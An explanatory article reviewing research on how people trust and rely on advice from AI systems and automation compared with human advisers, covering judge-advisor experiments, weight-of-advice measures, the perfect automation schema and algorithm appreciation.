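# How people rely on help from AI compared with help from another person

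## How can reliance on an AI helper and on a human helper be compared?

Psychologists, engineers and computer scientists compare how people respond to advice and practical help from AI systems and from other people. The older research deals mostly with automatic controllers, warning systems and statistical forecasts, while much of the recent work deals with language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The findings often seem to conflict, partly because researchers have measured different things: which helper people say they prefer, what they do with the help, and whether the help was good enough to justify what they did.

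The basic method is to give people the same advice but describe its source differently. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) asked 202 people to guess a person's weight from a photograph. Everyone then read the same suggestion, 163 pounds (the person weighed 164), and could revise their guess. Some read that an algorithm had computed the figure, and the others that it was the average guess of people in an earlier study. Both descriptions were true, because the researchers had averaged the guesses of 415 earlier participants, and averaging is a very simple algorithm. Participants who read about an algorithm moved 45% of the way towards the figure on average, compared with 30% for those who read about other people. Since the figure was the same for everyone, the difference must come from how its source was described.

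### Trust and reliance

Those percentages describe what people did with a number, not how much they trusted its source. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable to it. The agent may be a machine or another human. Reliance is the behaviour of following a helper's advice or leaving the task to it.

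Lee and See used a model from social psychology to connect trust and reliance. In this model, beliefs about the helper shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention may or may not lead to action. A machine operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on, or may find that switching it on takes more effort than it saves. Workload and confidence in one's own skill also matter. An employee who follows a scheduling program because the company requires it is relying on the program, but this doesn't show that the employee trusts it.

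Researchers studying trust between people had already faced this problem. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), writing about trust inside organisations, distinguished trust from cooperation and predictability, which resemble it. People cooperate with partners they distrust when some outside control would punish cheating. A manager who always punishes the bearer of bad news is predictable, but that gives staff no reason to take the risk of bringing it.

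People overrely on a helper when they follow it although their own judgement, or other evidence, would have served them better, and they underrely when they reject advice that would have improved the result. Older writing on automation uses the words "misuse" and "disuse", which Parasuraman and Riley set out in 1997. They described misuse as overreliance, which can lead people to monitor a machine poorly or make biased decisions, and disuse as neglect or underuse, which they said was commonly caused by false alarms. Lee and See give an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost part of their potential benefit.

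Saying that someone relies too much or too little on help requires judging how good the help was, which can't be done from a record of their behaviour alone. Someone who accepts nine suggestions out of ten may be relying too much on a poor adviser or too little on an excellent one.

### What trust rests on

Mayer and colleagues reduced the many qualities that make one person trust another to three: ability, benevolence and integrity. For trust in machines, Lee and See used a parallel list of performance, process and purpose, and matched it to the list for people.

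| Trust in a person | Trust in a machine | Where the match weakens |
|---|---|---|
| Ability: skill within a particular domain | Performance: what the machine does and how reliably | Least; both concern competence at a given task |
| Integrity: keeping to principles that the truster accepts | Process: how the machine works and whether its methods suit the situation | A suitable method is not a moral commitment |
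| Benevolence: wishing the truster well, apart from any profit | Purpose: why designers built the machine and whether the present use fits their intent | The intention belongs to the designers |

The concept of ability carries over fairly well from people to machines. A person's ability is specific to a domain, so a colleague may be excellent at technical analysis but a poor choice for calling an important customer. A machine's performance also varies by task.

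Integrity applies less well to machines. A person shows integrity by keeping to principles the truster finds acceptable. Consistency alone is not enough, as Mayer and colleagues pointed out, because a person can be consistently selfish. The nearest equivalent for a machine is having methods that the user can understand and that seem capable of doing the job.

The match is weakest for benevolence. Mayer and colleagues had in mind someone like a mentor who helps a protégé without obligation or reward. Lee and See wrote that automation has no intentions of its own but embodies those of its designers. This only partly resolves the mismatch, because a product can do exactly what its designers intended and still do little for the person using it. Lee and See also expected people to attribute motives to machines as machines became more sophisticated and took on human traits such as speech. This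 applies more to chatbots than to the controllers they were writing about.

Trust between people is also mutual, unlike trust in machines. Each person knows that the other is forming a view of them. Lee and See describe an experiment from 2000 by Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan in which participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant and could hand over control of a pump. Some could hand it to an automatic controller, and others to what they believed was another operator, though the same controller ran the pump in both cases. Participants who thought they came across as untrustworthy were more willing to delegate to the supposed human. There was no such link with the automatic controller, where the decision was more closely tied to how much participants trusted it. A measure of reliance on a person may therefore partly reflect how participants think that person sees them.

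Trust can also develop in a different order. Between people, particularly in close relationships, it tends to start from reliable conduct and end in something like faith, whereas operators who had read a description of a machine's purpose sometimes started with faith. Centeio Jorge, Bouman and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the effect of automation failure on the human's trustworthiness*, add from their reading of the literature that a general readiness to trust people differs from a general readiness to trust automation, and that people find it hard to trust something that cannot feel guilt or betrayal as they do. Because of these differences, if researchers give the same trust questionnaire to people who have met a human adviser and people who have met a machine, equal scores do not necessarily mean that the two groups have the same attitude.

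### The judge-advisor experiment

Measures of behaviour avoid part of this difficulty. Most of them come from one kind of experiment, the judge-advisor system, in which the participant is the "judge" who makes the decision. *Algorithm appreciation* used this design in its experiment with the photograph, and *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), an experiment with advice from several AIs, describes it as widely adopted in research on people and AI.

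1. The participant sees a problem and gives a first answer, often with a rating of confidence.
2. The participant sees the advice, with or without a statement of where it comes from.
3. The participant gives a final answer, which may be the same as before.

Unless participants give a first answer before they see the advice, a researcher cannot tell whether the advice had any effect when they agree with it, because those participants may already have held that view.

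When the answers are numbers, researchers usually compute the weight of advice, the fraction of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that the participant then travels:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a participant first says 100, reads advice of 160, and settles on 130. The participant has moved 30 out of a possible 60, so the weight of advice is 0.5. A participant who stays at 100 scores 0, and one who adopts 160 scores 1.

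The ratio can fall below 0, rise above 1, or be undefined. If the participant ends at 172, beyond the advice, it is 1.2. If the participant moves away from the advice, to 94, it is −0.1. When the first estimate is close to the advice, small changes can produce large values. For example, moving from 158 to 164 after advice of 160 gives a ratio of 3. When the first estimate equals the advice, the denominator is zero and the weight of advice is undefined, even though the participant may have become much more confident.

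Researchers deal with these cases differently. Logg and colleagues set values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues (2021), in *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, allowed ratios from −5 to 5 because their participants answered on a sliding scale of confidence and could end up more confident than the adviser. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) excludes cases where the first forecast and the advice were fewer than five units apart, and limits the remaining ratios to between 0 and 1.

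That last paper shows how much such choices matter, because it reports two measures for the same forecasting experiment. Participants' weight of advice was 0.41 for a personal AI and 0.44 for a human expert. A statistical model fitted to all the forecasts together put both at 0.55. The two sources are about equal on either measure, but both values are more than 0.1 higher in the model. Comparing a figure for AI advice from one paper with a figure for human advice from another is therefore risky, so the comparison has to be made within a single experiment.

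Different behavior can also produce the same average. A mean of 0.5 may come from a group in which everyone moved halfway toward the advice, or from one in which half adopted the advice and half ignored it. Vodrahalli and colleagues therefore measured separately whether participants moved the slider by at least the width of its knob and, if they did, how far they moved it.

### Four comparisons

Experiments that compare AI and human help take four main forms, and people can favour the AI in one but not in another without contradiction.

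The photograph experiment kept the content the same and changed only the label, which isolates the effect of believing that advice comes from one source or the other. However, participants may overlook a label that is only a few words or an icon. *Label Over Logic?* (2026), an experiment on how people judge faulty arguments, checked whether participants knew the stated source. Overall, 82.2% of their answers were correct, but only 67.3% were correct when the label described an AI with human assistance. When participants have missed the label, a finding of "no difference" is weak evidence that the source does not matter.

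A more refined design varies the label and the writing style separately. *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026) presented each piece of advice in three styles: neutral and analytical like an AI, structured like a professional, and chatty like a member of an online forum. The facts, figures, core reasoning and direction of the recommendation stayed the same. Some participants saw the matching label, some saw no label, and some saw a wrong one. *Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026) describes the same design, with the wrong labels rotated so that each style appeared under each of the other two labels. Comparing the three groups lets researchers test whether readers respond to the label or to the style.

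Other researchers give some participants a real AI adviser and others a real human one. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, asked people how they would split a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Before deciding, some discussed the question in a live chat with ChatGPT, some discussed it with another participant, and some had no adviser. A live chat is much closer to ordinary life than a number labelled as coming from an AI or a person, but the advisers also differ in many ways at once. The AI wrote an average of 525 words per conversation, compared with 64.5 for the human advisers. It also shared more facts, gave more reasons and agreed with people more. Participants rated the AI as far more trustworthy, by 0.92 standard deviations, but the design makes it impossible to tell how much of that gap is due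 to the adviser being an AI and how much to it writing eight times as many words.

In that experiment, donations averaged £25.80 after a chat with the AI, £28.30 after a chat with a person and £30.40 with no advice, differences small enough to be due to chance. These results don't establish that people relied on both advisers equally, or on neither. When advisers named a sum, the AI's suggestions averaged £36.70 and the humans' £35.90. Advisers who recommend nearly the same amount will tend to produce similar donations even if people rely on one much more than on the other.

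Another problem with live chat is that participants may now doubt that their human partner is human. Maier and colleagues told everyone that the experiment involved no deception, yet only 64% of the people who talked to a human believed that they had. Everyone who talked to the AI knew it. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports a similar result for conversations in which an AI or a person tried to persuade participants: 94% recognised the AI, while 53% of those who faced a human took their partner for an AI. Some participants in a "human" condition are therefore responding to what they think is an AI, which makes a study harder to interpret if it doesn't check what they believed. Maier and colleagues did check, and repeated their main analyses with only the participants who believed they had a human adviser. Nearly all the results held, so the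 problem does not invalidate their experiment.

In the remaining two forms of comparison, people choose whose answer to use. Logg and colleagues tested both in one experiment, in which participants estimated how American states ranked by number of departing air passengers and could earn a bonus for accuracy. Of those choosing between a statistical model's estimate and another participant's, 88% staked their bonus on the model's, compared with 66% of those choosing between the model's estimate and their own. Both groups had practically the same confidence in the model, but people rated their own estimates above a stranger's, so fewer chose the model over themselves. A choice between a helper and oneself therefore depends on people's opinions of both, and refusing to use a machine in such a study may reflect only ordinary overconfidence.

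People's choice of helper does not reliably show how they will use the advice. According to *The impact of hybrid human–algorithm advice and cost on advice solicitation* (2025), preferences that appear when people pick a source often vanish or reverse when they revise their own estimates. In its two experiments on geopolitical forecasting, participants tended to pick advisers that combined human and algorithm, but their revisions did not differ by the source they had picked. In *Factors affecting preferences between judgmental and algorithmic forecasts*, Harvey and De Baets suggest that a difference in method may also explain a conflict in the forecasting literature. Feedback on results had seemed to turn people against algorithms in one group of tasks and towards them in another, but studies of the first group had measured choices, while studies of the second had measured advice-taking.

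### What a fair comparison holds equal

To attribute a difference in reliance to the source of the advice, a researcher has to rule out other explanations. The AI and the human should give the same figure or recommendation, in the same words unless the study is about wording. Participants should also be told that the two are equally accurate. Vodrahalli and colleagues told participants in both groups that their adviser was right 80% of the time, and showed both groups advice drawn from the same pool of human answers. Participants may not believe such a statement, but without it they may assume that one adviser is better, and it would be sensible rather than prejudiced to act on that assumption.

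Many comparisons fail to hold expertise constant. An experiment that compares a computer with a doctor varies professional standing as well as the kind of helper, and Logg and colleagues object that no one can say how much weight a single expert's opinion deserves. In their own passenger experiment, the imbalance favors the machine. Participants read that experienced transportation analysts had built a sophisticated model, while the human alternative was another participant. The 88% result therefore shows that people prefer a well-credentialled model to an unknown amateur, which is narrower than a preference for machines over people. The photograph experiment is fairer on this point because both labels referred to the pooled guesses of earlier participants.

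Both the judge's and the helper's incentives matter. Vodrahalli and colleagues based participants' bonuses on their answers both before and after the advice, which gave them a reason to take the first answer seriously. If only the final answer counts, as in the photograph experiment, some people may make a careless first guess and then move a long way toward the advice. That would raise the weight of advice for both labels but might not change the difference between them. With live helpers, the human adviser's motives also matter. The people who advised on the £97 were strangers recruited online for a single session, and a friend or a paid professional might well have written more than 64.5 words.

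## What do people expect of each kind of helper before it has done anything?

People often have a view of how well a helper will do before they have seen it work. In *The Perceived Utility of Human and Automated Aids*, Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues (2002) asked students at Cameron University in Oklahoma to look for a camouflaged soldier in 200 slides with the help of an aid, and to predict how many errors the aid would make. They told the students that the aid was imperfect, and described the human aid as an earlier participant. The students still predicted only 14.19 errors on average from the machine, compared with 46.17 from the human, so they expected the machine to be right about 93% of the time and the person about 77%.

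*A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001), a report by the same group for the US Army Research Laboratory, describes the task in more detail. The slides showed terrain at Fort Sill, an army post, for about three quarters of a second each. About half contained a soldier, so someone guessing at random would make roughly 100 errors. Students learned that the machine, a "contrast detector", scanned each photograph for contrasts that might indicate a human being. It then displayed "present" with a red circle or "absent" with a green one. From this description, a student would know what the program looks for but have little reason to expect it to be right 93% of the time.

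### Few expected errors, little use

In three experiments with nearly 275 students, Dzindolet and colleagues found that students favoured the machine over the human aid in their predictions, but were more likely to underrely on the machine than on the human. In general, they also tended to favour their own judgement.

*A Framework of Automation Use* describes an experiment in which students gave their own answer to each slide and rated their confidence before they saw a contrast detector's answer. After 200 slides, some of them learned how many errors they and the detector had made. The students could then earn 50 cents in cafeteria coupons for every correct decision in ten randomly chosen trials, and had to choose whether their own decisions or the detector's would count. Even among those who had learned that the detector made far fewer errors than they did, 81% chose their own. In a similar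 experiment by Moes and colleagues in 1999, 67% of students ignored an aid that had made half as many errors as they had.

The students also had to justify their choice in writing. In one of the experiments, only 23% wrote that they trusted the aid less than they trusted themselves, so distrust of the machine can't be the whole explanation, at least by the students' own account.

Dzindolet and colleagues argue that people also compare how well they expect an aid to do with how well they expect to do themselves. A student who expects the machine to make 14 errors and expects to make only 10 has no reason to use it. However, this doesn't explain the 81%, who had seen both totals.

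The order of events also mattered. In another experiment with the slides, students saw the detector's verdict before they answered. They answered wrongly on 27% of the slides where the detector was wrong and on 13% of those where it was right. They therefore overrelied on the detector, following its wrong verdicts more often than they rejected its correct ones. The two procedures differed in more than timing, since one asked for an answer to each slide and the other for a single choice at the end. Still, students from the same university, doing nearly the same task, relied on the same kind of aid too much in one procedure and too little in the other. People's expectations of a machine are therefore a poor predictor of how much they will use it.

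### The perfect automation schema

Dzindolet and colleagues proposed that people hold a "perfect automation" schema, to explain why students rated the machine higher but used it less. In psychology, a schema is an organised set of expectations about a kind of thing, which affects what people notice and remember about it. People with this schema believe that machines perform almost without error, so they lose a lot of trust in a machine when they see it make a mistake. They lose less trust in a human helper who makes a mistake because they already expected humans to make them.

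The researchers inferred the schema from the high expectation and low rate of use they observed. Participants also expected less than perfection, since they estimated 14 errors in 200 and had taken in at least some of the warning. The idea nevertheless became a standard account of how people see machines. Later researchers cite Madhavan and Wiegmann's 2007 review of trust in humans and in automation, among other works, for the claim that people start with higher expectations of technical aids than of human ones, and lose more trust in the technical aids after a failure.

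Thirteen years after the soldier experiments, *Measuring Individual Differences in the Perfect Automation Schema* (2015) introduced a questionnaire to find out who holds the belief. Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, describe it. It has ten statements, which people rate from 1 for strong disagreement to 5 for strong agreement, and they fall into two groups:

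- *High expectations*, for example that one can always count on automated systems to make accurate decisions.
- *All-or-none beliefs*, for example that an automated system that makes an error is broken.

The two groups of statements correlated only weakly, so many people who expect a great deal from machines don't think that one error means the machine is broken. Only the all-or-none beliefs predicted how far trust fell after an error. This fits poorly with the original idea that errors reduce trust so much because expectations were high. The schema seems to combine two beliefs that need not go together. Later researchers also found that answers to the statements within each group were not consistent enough with each other, and they wrote an updated version.

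The sample statements are also only about machines. Agreeing that automated systems are always accurate doesn't show that someone thinks less of people. A questionnaire would need matching statements about human helpers to show that. An older scale, from 1993, measures how readily people become complacent about automation and does include some direct comparisons, such as feeling safer depositing money at a cash machine than with a human teller. That scale also mentions video recorders and card catalogues, however, and Merritt and colleagues wrote their own items about automation in general so that the items would not go out of date. But respondents to general statements think of whatever technology they know best, so people answering in 2015 and 2026 may have very different "automated systems" in mind.

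### Why a machine might start with more trust

Lucas, Becerik-Gerber and Roll (2024), in *Calibrating workers' trust in intelligent automated systems*, suggest why people could trust a machine before they have any evidence about it. People usually can't tell whether a stranger means well, so they prefer to watch what the stranger does before trusting them. They trust without watching first mainly when doing so has an obvious benefit, as when they need to ask someone for help. But a machine's purpose is visible from the start. Workers who see a robot moving boxes in a warehouse tend to assume that someone designed it to do this without hurting them, and they trust it on that basis before they know how well it works.

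Lucas and colleagues point out that this assumption can be wrong, because people may credit a system with a good purpose even when its developers built it for selfish reasons or never considered users' safety. They apply the same reasoning to ChatGPT, whose early users often trusted its output although it turned out to invent references. They suggest that people trusted it quickly because they had a lot to gain from it. This is plausible, but they give it as an illustration and did not measure what those users expected.

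People start with different assumptions. *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence*, a review of research on trust, describes a "machine heuristic", the tendency to see automation as safer and more trustworthy than people. Some people apply it much more than others, and those who feel confident about using automated systems also tend to trust them more. Individuals can therefore differ widely from an average such as 14.19 errors.

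### Three experiments with an experienced colleague

Rieger, Roesler and Manzey (2022), in *Challenging presumed technological superiority when working with (artificial) colleagues*, found that people trusted a human helper more than an artificial one, contrary to the standard account. They had expected to find the perfect automation schema again, and in a stronger form for AI, because people might see a system that learns as more of an expert than one with fixed rules.

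They ran three online experiments between November 2020 and April 2021, before the release of ChatGPT. The final samples had 281, 268 and 274 participants. Each participant made ten decisions with the help of a recommendation, which came from one of three sources:

- an AI, described as an innovative technology using deep neural networks
- a decision support system, described as well established and using a fixed algorithm
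- a colleague with considerable experience of similar cases

All participants read that their source was more than 90% reliable and that such support was now widely used. Half received only correct recommendations, and the other half received one obviously wrong recommendation, in the seventh case.

The tasks were chosen to differ in how personal and mechanical they were. In the loan experiment, participants decided how much to lend to fictional applicants with jobs, families and debts. In the X-ray experiment, they estimated what share of a simulated scan was brighter than a given shade of grey, which stood for possibly malignant tissue. In the chemical plant experiment, they estimated the share of orange dots in a picture of orange and blue ones, which stood for reactive particles in a container.

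Afterwards, participants rated their trust in the source from 0 to 100. They also rated, on seven-point scales, whether it took responsibility for its actions and whether they would want such a source to judge them on its own.

| Task | Rating | Human expert | AI | Decision support system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | Trust (0–100) | 84.73 | 76.35 | 78.31 |
| | Responsibility (1–7) | 5.08 | 3.66 | 3.40 |
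| | Willing to be judged by it (1–7) | 2.79 | 3.68 | 3.93 |
| X-rays | Trust | 82.60 | 65.74 | 69.57 |
| | Responsibility | 5.07 | 2.68 | 2.99 |
| | Willing to be judged by it | 2.19 | 2.35 | 3.10 |
| Chemical plant | Trust | 78.75 | 66.75 | 67.13 |
| | Responsibility | 4.42 | 2.81 | 2.80 |
| | Willing to be judged by it | 2.35 | 3.30 | 3.03 |

Participants trusted the human more than either technical system in all three tasks, and the gap between human and AI was widest for the X-rays, at nearly 17 points. The chemical plant result is perhaps the most surprising, because a computer can count orange dots exactly and a person can only estimate them, yet participants trusted the colleague 12 points more. They can't have been considering only which source was better suited to the task. Trust differed little between the learning AI and the fixed algorithm.

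In the loan experiment, participants trusted the human expert more, even though they thought all three sources were about equally reliable and followed their recommendations about equally closely. In the soldier experiments, by contrast, the machine had the better ratings, but people still used it less.

Participants also underestimated every kind of source. On average, they put its reliability at 85% for loans, 77% for X-rays and 75% for the chemical plant, although the recommendations they saw were right in nine or ten cases out of ten. People with a perfect automation schema should have overestimated at least the machines. Rieger and colleagues called their result an "imperfect automation schema".

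Participants gave these ratings after ten decisions, unlike the predictions in the soldier experiments, so the ratings reflect what they had seen as well as what they had expected. But the three sources performed equally well, so the differences in ratings must come from beliefs about the source. The researchers also removed anyone who couldn't identify their source in a check before the task, so that the results wouldn't be affected by participants overlooking the label.

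Other features of the method call for more caution. The experiments lasted about ten minutes, and no one knows how many participants believed that an experienced colleague was evaluating the cases. The researchers also excluded 77 people who had followed the obviously wrong recommendation exactly, because they couldn't tell whether these people were inattentive or too trusting. Some of them may have been the participants who trusted their source most. Measuring trust with a single question is less of a worry, because when the researchers repeated part of the X-ray experiment with an established trust questionnaire, the two measures agreed closely (a correlation of 0.84).

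Participants' order of preference changed when they imagined being judged themselves. They were more willing to have an AI or a decision support system assess their own loan application than to have a human do it. In the chemical plant case, they imagined living near where the containers would be stored, and they preferred the AI to the human. For the X-rays, they preferred only the decision support system, and the AI and the human were about equally unpopular.

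Rieger and colleagues suggest that people who are being judged want fairness and freedom from personal bias, and that they associate these with machines. The experiments did not test this explanation. Despite the reversal, people were reluctant to let any of the three judge them alone, and were most reluctant about the human. Every average for willingness was below 4, the middle of the scale.

### Novices and experts

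The most obvious difference between the 2002 and 2022 experiments is the human helper. In the 2002 soldier experiments, the helper was an earlier participant who had no more training than the students and less than a second to look at each slide. Expecting 46 errors from such a person seems reasonable, and is weak evidence of how people view human helpers in general. In the 2022 experiments, the helper was a colleague with long experience of the job.

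In 1997, Lerch, Prietula and Kulik compared advice from people with advice from an expert system, a program that applies rules taken from specialists. They found that people trusted the system more only when the human adviser was a novice. The airline passenger experiment by Logg and colleagues had a similar imbalance in expertise between the machine and the person.

Rieger, Kugler and colleagues (2024), in *The (Im)perfect Automation Schema*, tested the explanation directly. They used a simulated X-ray task again, and told different participants that their support came from an AI, a human expert or a human novice. Trust and perceived reliability were highest for the expert, lower for the AI and lowest for the novice. So even with the same task and method, the AI was rated above or below the human depending on whether the human was a novice or an expert. This explains much of the conflict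 between the earlier results, but not the gap between expectation and use in the soldier experiments, where students underrelied on the machine even compared with a novice.

The 2024 result also makes "imperfect automation schema" a slightly misleading name. *Imperfect Automation Schema*, a short glossary entry by Rieger, Manzey and colleagues, first defines the term as lower trust in AI-based support than in human support, but ends by comparing AI with human experts. Only the comparison with experts fits the evidence, since participants trusted the AI more than the novice. People seem to trust machines more than an untrained person but less than a specialist, and it isn't clear that this ranking requires a general belief that machines are perfect or imperfect.

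One experiment with doctors does not fit this ordering, which would put a radiologist's advice ahead of an AI's. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, physicians received X-rays with correct diagnostic advice, which the researchers labelled as coming from either an AI or a human radiologist. The physicians rated the advice higher in quality when it was labelled as coming from an AI. The radiology trade publication AuntMinnie reports in *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts* that this was true of radiologists as well as of doctors in internal and emergency medicine.

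The studies measured different things, which may explain part of the disagreement. The physicians judged specific advice with the X-ray in front of them and had the training to evaluate it. Participants in the other experiments rated their trust in a source after a short task that was new to them. People may rely on a human expert's standing mostly when they can't assess the advice themselves, but no one has shown this by comparing the two groups in one experiment.

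### What people credit to each source

In the 2022 experiments, every participant had read that their source was more than 90% reliable, so the human expert must have seemed to offer something besides accuracy. Researchers have found or proposed several qualities that people associate more with one kind of helper than the other.

People expect machines to be objective, and this is the best documented of the expectations that favor machines. Dijkstra, Liebrand and Timminga (1998), in *Persuasiveness of expert systems*, had 84 people consider advice that used the same arguments whether it came from an expert system or a human adviser. Participants thought the expert system was more objective and more rational. They also thought the problem was easier when the advice carried the expert system's name and was written as production rules ("if this, then that"). Since the arguments were identical,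 participants judged the expert system more objective because of what they already believed about computers. They had limited grounds for that belief, because the rules in an expert system usually come from human specialists.

Rieger and colleagues attribute people's greater willingness to let a machine judge them partly to consistency and objectivity, which are closely related. But a system that applies the same rules to everyone may overlook whatever is unusual about a particular person, which Rieger and colleagues mention as a common fear among people who face an automated decision. People tend to credit humans with the ability to take account of context, which partly means not treating every case the same way. An applicant with an ordinary case might well prefer consistency, while one with an unusual history might prefer a human who will listen.

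Prahl and van Swol (2021), in *Out with the Humans, in with the Machines*, asked participants to make a series of forecasts about management or humanitarian planning, with advice from a human, a machine, or one followed by the other. Participants rated the human advisers as more expert, more useful and more similar to themselves than the machines, though similarity has nothing directly to do with skill. Rieger and colleagues, drawing on Madhavan and Wiegmann's review, suggest that people may care about a helper's intuition and broad knowledge of the subject when they are working with it, and that these matter less when the same helper is judging them.

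The clearest advantage for humans is accountability. In the X-ray experiment, participants rated the human 5.07 out of 7 for taking responsibility and the AI only 2.68. Relative to the scale, this gap was much larger than the gap in trust. Participants rated the AI no higher than the decision support system, although the researchers had expected a system that learns to seem more responsible for what it does. These ratings seem fairly accurate, because a program can't answer for a mistake or suffer for it as a colleague can.

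There is less direct evidence about care, because none of these experiments measured whether participants thought the helper wished them well. Lucas and colleagues describe an assumption of useful purpose, which is much weaker than confidence that someone cares about you. That assumption might be enough for help with a spreadsheet but not with a divorce.

### Expectations of language models

Most of this evidence comes from systems that gave a number or a verdict. A language model can discuss a person's circumstances in a considerate tone, which might make people less likely to associate care and attention to context with humans.

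*People struggle to distinguish human and AI ethical advice, trust both* (2026), a post from the International Society for Presence Research (ISPR), introduces an account of a study by Wharton School researchers. Participants said at first that they would rather have moral and ethical advice from a human. But they struggled to tell the AI's advice from the human's, and their aversion to AI advice shrank as they saw more of it. Their stated preference therefore had more to do with the source than with anything they could recognise in the advice.

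The preference for a human adviser can still be rational. Someone may want moral advice from a person who has had to live with their own decisions, or who will still be around to answer for the advice next year. They could want this even if they couldn't tell the person's advice from the AI's. But if people preferred humans because they expected the AI's advice to be cold or crude, reading it would give them a good reason to change their minds. The effect of exposure suggests that at least some people preferred humans for this reason.

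Ratings of live conversations also suggest that people can think very highly of an AI after talking with it. In the £97 lottery experiment by Maier and colleagues, for example, participants gave ChatGPT high trust ratings. But the human adviser was again a stranger with no special knowledge, so this may repeat the earlier comparison between a machine and a novice. The result doesn't show that people would rate ChatGPT above an experienced financial adviser or a priest.

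High expectations of a language model can also reduce trust in it. *Emotionless competition at work* (2025), from the Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society (HIIG), describes tools such as ChatGPT as often faster and more accurate than human colleagues. It reports that people's trust in AI falters when they compare themselves with it and feel inferior. Neither the perfect nor the imperfect automation schema predicts this, because in both, people withhold trust when they doubt the machine's performance. Here they seem to withhold it because the machine performs well. A human expert can also make a novice feel inferior, so only a comparison of the two could show that the effect is specific to machines.

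*Implications of AI Involvement for Trust in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026) starts from the observation that AI is entering the work of professionals in medicine, finance and law, so advice that used to come from one expert now has several contributors. In the 2022 experiments, the colleague reached a judgement unaided. A patient who trusts a doctor more than an AI may now be trusting a doctor who has consulted one, and researchers who label advice "human expert" can't be sure that participants still picture a person working alone.

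## Do people give the same advice more weight when it is said to come from an AI?

Logg and colleagues found that people gave the same advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person, and named this *algorithm appreciation*. Researchers call it *algorithm aversion* when people instead prefer a human source to an algorithm that is as good or better. Psychologists long assumed that people would give a machine's advice less weight than a person's. In 1954 Paul Meehl published a book reporting that statistical formulas made better predictions than human experts, and experts who heard about such results were sceptical. According to Logg and colleagues, anecdotes like this became received wisdom decades before anyone tested them.

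### Photographs, songs and blind dates

Because people may expect a computer to be good at estimating a fact such as someone's weight, Logg and colleagues also tested matters of taste. They showed 215 people the earlier chart positions of ten songs and asked them to predict where each would rank on that week's Billboard Hot 100, an American music chart. Another 286 people read a description of a man or a woman, saw a photograph of a possible date, and predicted how attractive and funny the first person would find the second, and how much they would enjoy a dinner together. The advice was again an average of earlier participants' answers.

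| Task | Algorithm label | Human label | Weight of advice, algorithm | Weight of advice, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight from a photograph | An algorithm's calculations from past participants' estimates | The average estimate of past participants | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Song ranks | An algorithm | 275 other participants, combined | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Romantic attraction | An algorithm | 48 people in another study | 0.38 | 0.26 |
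| Photograph, with new participants | An algorithm | Another participant | 0.50 | 0.35 |

Labeling advice as coming from an algorithm increased the weight people gave it by between 0.12 and 0.16 in every task. The gap was as wide for the songs as for any other task, even though the human label gave the number of people behind the advice, which should have made it seem reliable, and the algorithm label gave no details. Some of the gap in the last row is reasonable, because a single stranger's guess isn't worth much.

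When Logg and colleagues asked 226 people what an algorithm is, 42% described mathematics, an equation or a calculation, and 26% described a step-by-step procedure. Participants may therefore have taken the "algorithm" label to mean that someone had calculated the answer. They may have moved their estimates further toward the advice because they expected it to be more accurate, whether or not they liked machines. In the first photograph experiment, their confidence in their own estimate also rose by about 9 points out of 100 after the algorithm's advice, compared with 4 or 5 points after other people's.

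People can give an algorithm's advice more weight than a person's and still give it too little. In a further experiment with 671 people, Logg and colleagues told some participants that their advice came from one person picked at random out of 314, and others that an algorithm had based it on the estimates of all 314. When two people are equally good at guessing, it is usually best to average their guesses, which gives the other person's guess a weight of 0.5. An average of 314 guesses deserves nearly all the weight, since the participant's own guess is only one more. Participants gave the single person's advice a weight of 0.24, which was 0.26 below the ideal, and the algorithm's advice a weight of 0.34, which was 0.66 below.

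Experts on advice failed to predict algorithm appreciation. Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers, recruited through a professional mailing list and personal requests, to predict the results of the matchmaking experiment. The researchers saw the original materials and read how people usually respond to advice, and an accurate prediction raised their chance of winning $100. On average, they predicted that people would give the human advice 0.14 more weight than the algorithm's, but participants had given it 0.11 less. Senior researchers did no better than graduate students. The researchers may have been wrong partly because other papers often cited a 2015 paper by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey as proof of a general aversion to algorithms, although its main finding concerned people who had just seen an algorithm make mistakes.

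### One's own judgement, and an expert's

In the airline passenger experiment, the preference for the algorithm weakened but didn't disappear when the alternative was the participant's own judgement. Participants chose before seeing any information about the state, so they had not yet made their own estimates. In the soldier experiments, by contrast, most students backed their own decisions after working through all the slides. People may be more reluctant to give up judgements they have already made, though the two tasks differed in many other ways.

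Experience also reduced the effect. Logg and colleagues compared 301 members of the public with 70 American national security professionals, who made forecasts at work more often. Besides the photograph, everyone got three questions about the future:

- whether Tesla would deliver more than 80,000 battery-powered cars in 2016
- whether a North American or EU government, or the EU itself, would impose sanctions over a cyber attack or cyber espionage by the end of that year
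- whether the United Kingdom would formally begin leaving the European Union before July 2017

The advice on these questions came from a forecasting tournament, and participants were told that it came either from an algorithm or from the tournament's forecasters. Members of the public gave the advice more weight when it was attributed to the algorithm. The professionals gave it little weight in either case, which looks more like a general reluctance to take advice than a distrust of machines.

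That reluctance seems to have made the professionals less accurate. Logg and colleagues scored each forecast with the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities given to the event happening and not happening. It runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for complete confidence in the wrong outcome. The two groups were about equally accurate with advice from people, but the public did better than the professionals with the algorithm's advice.

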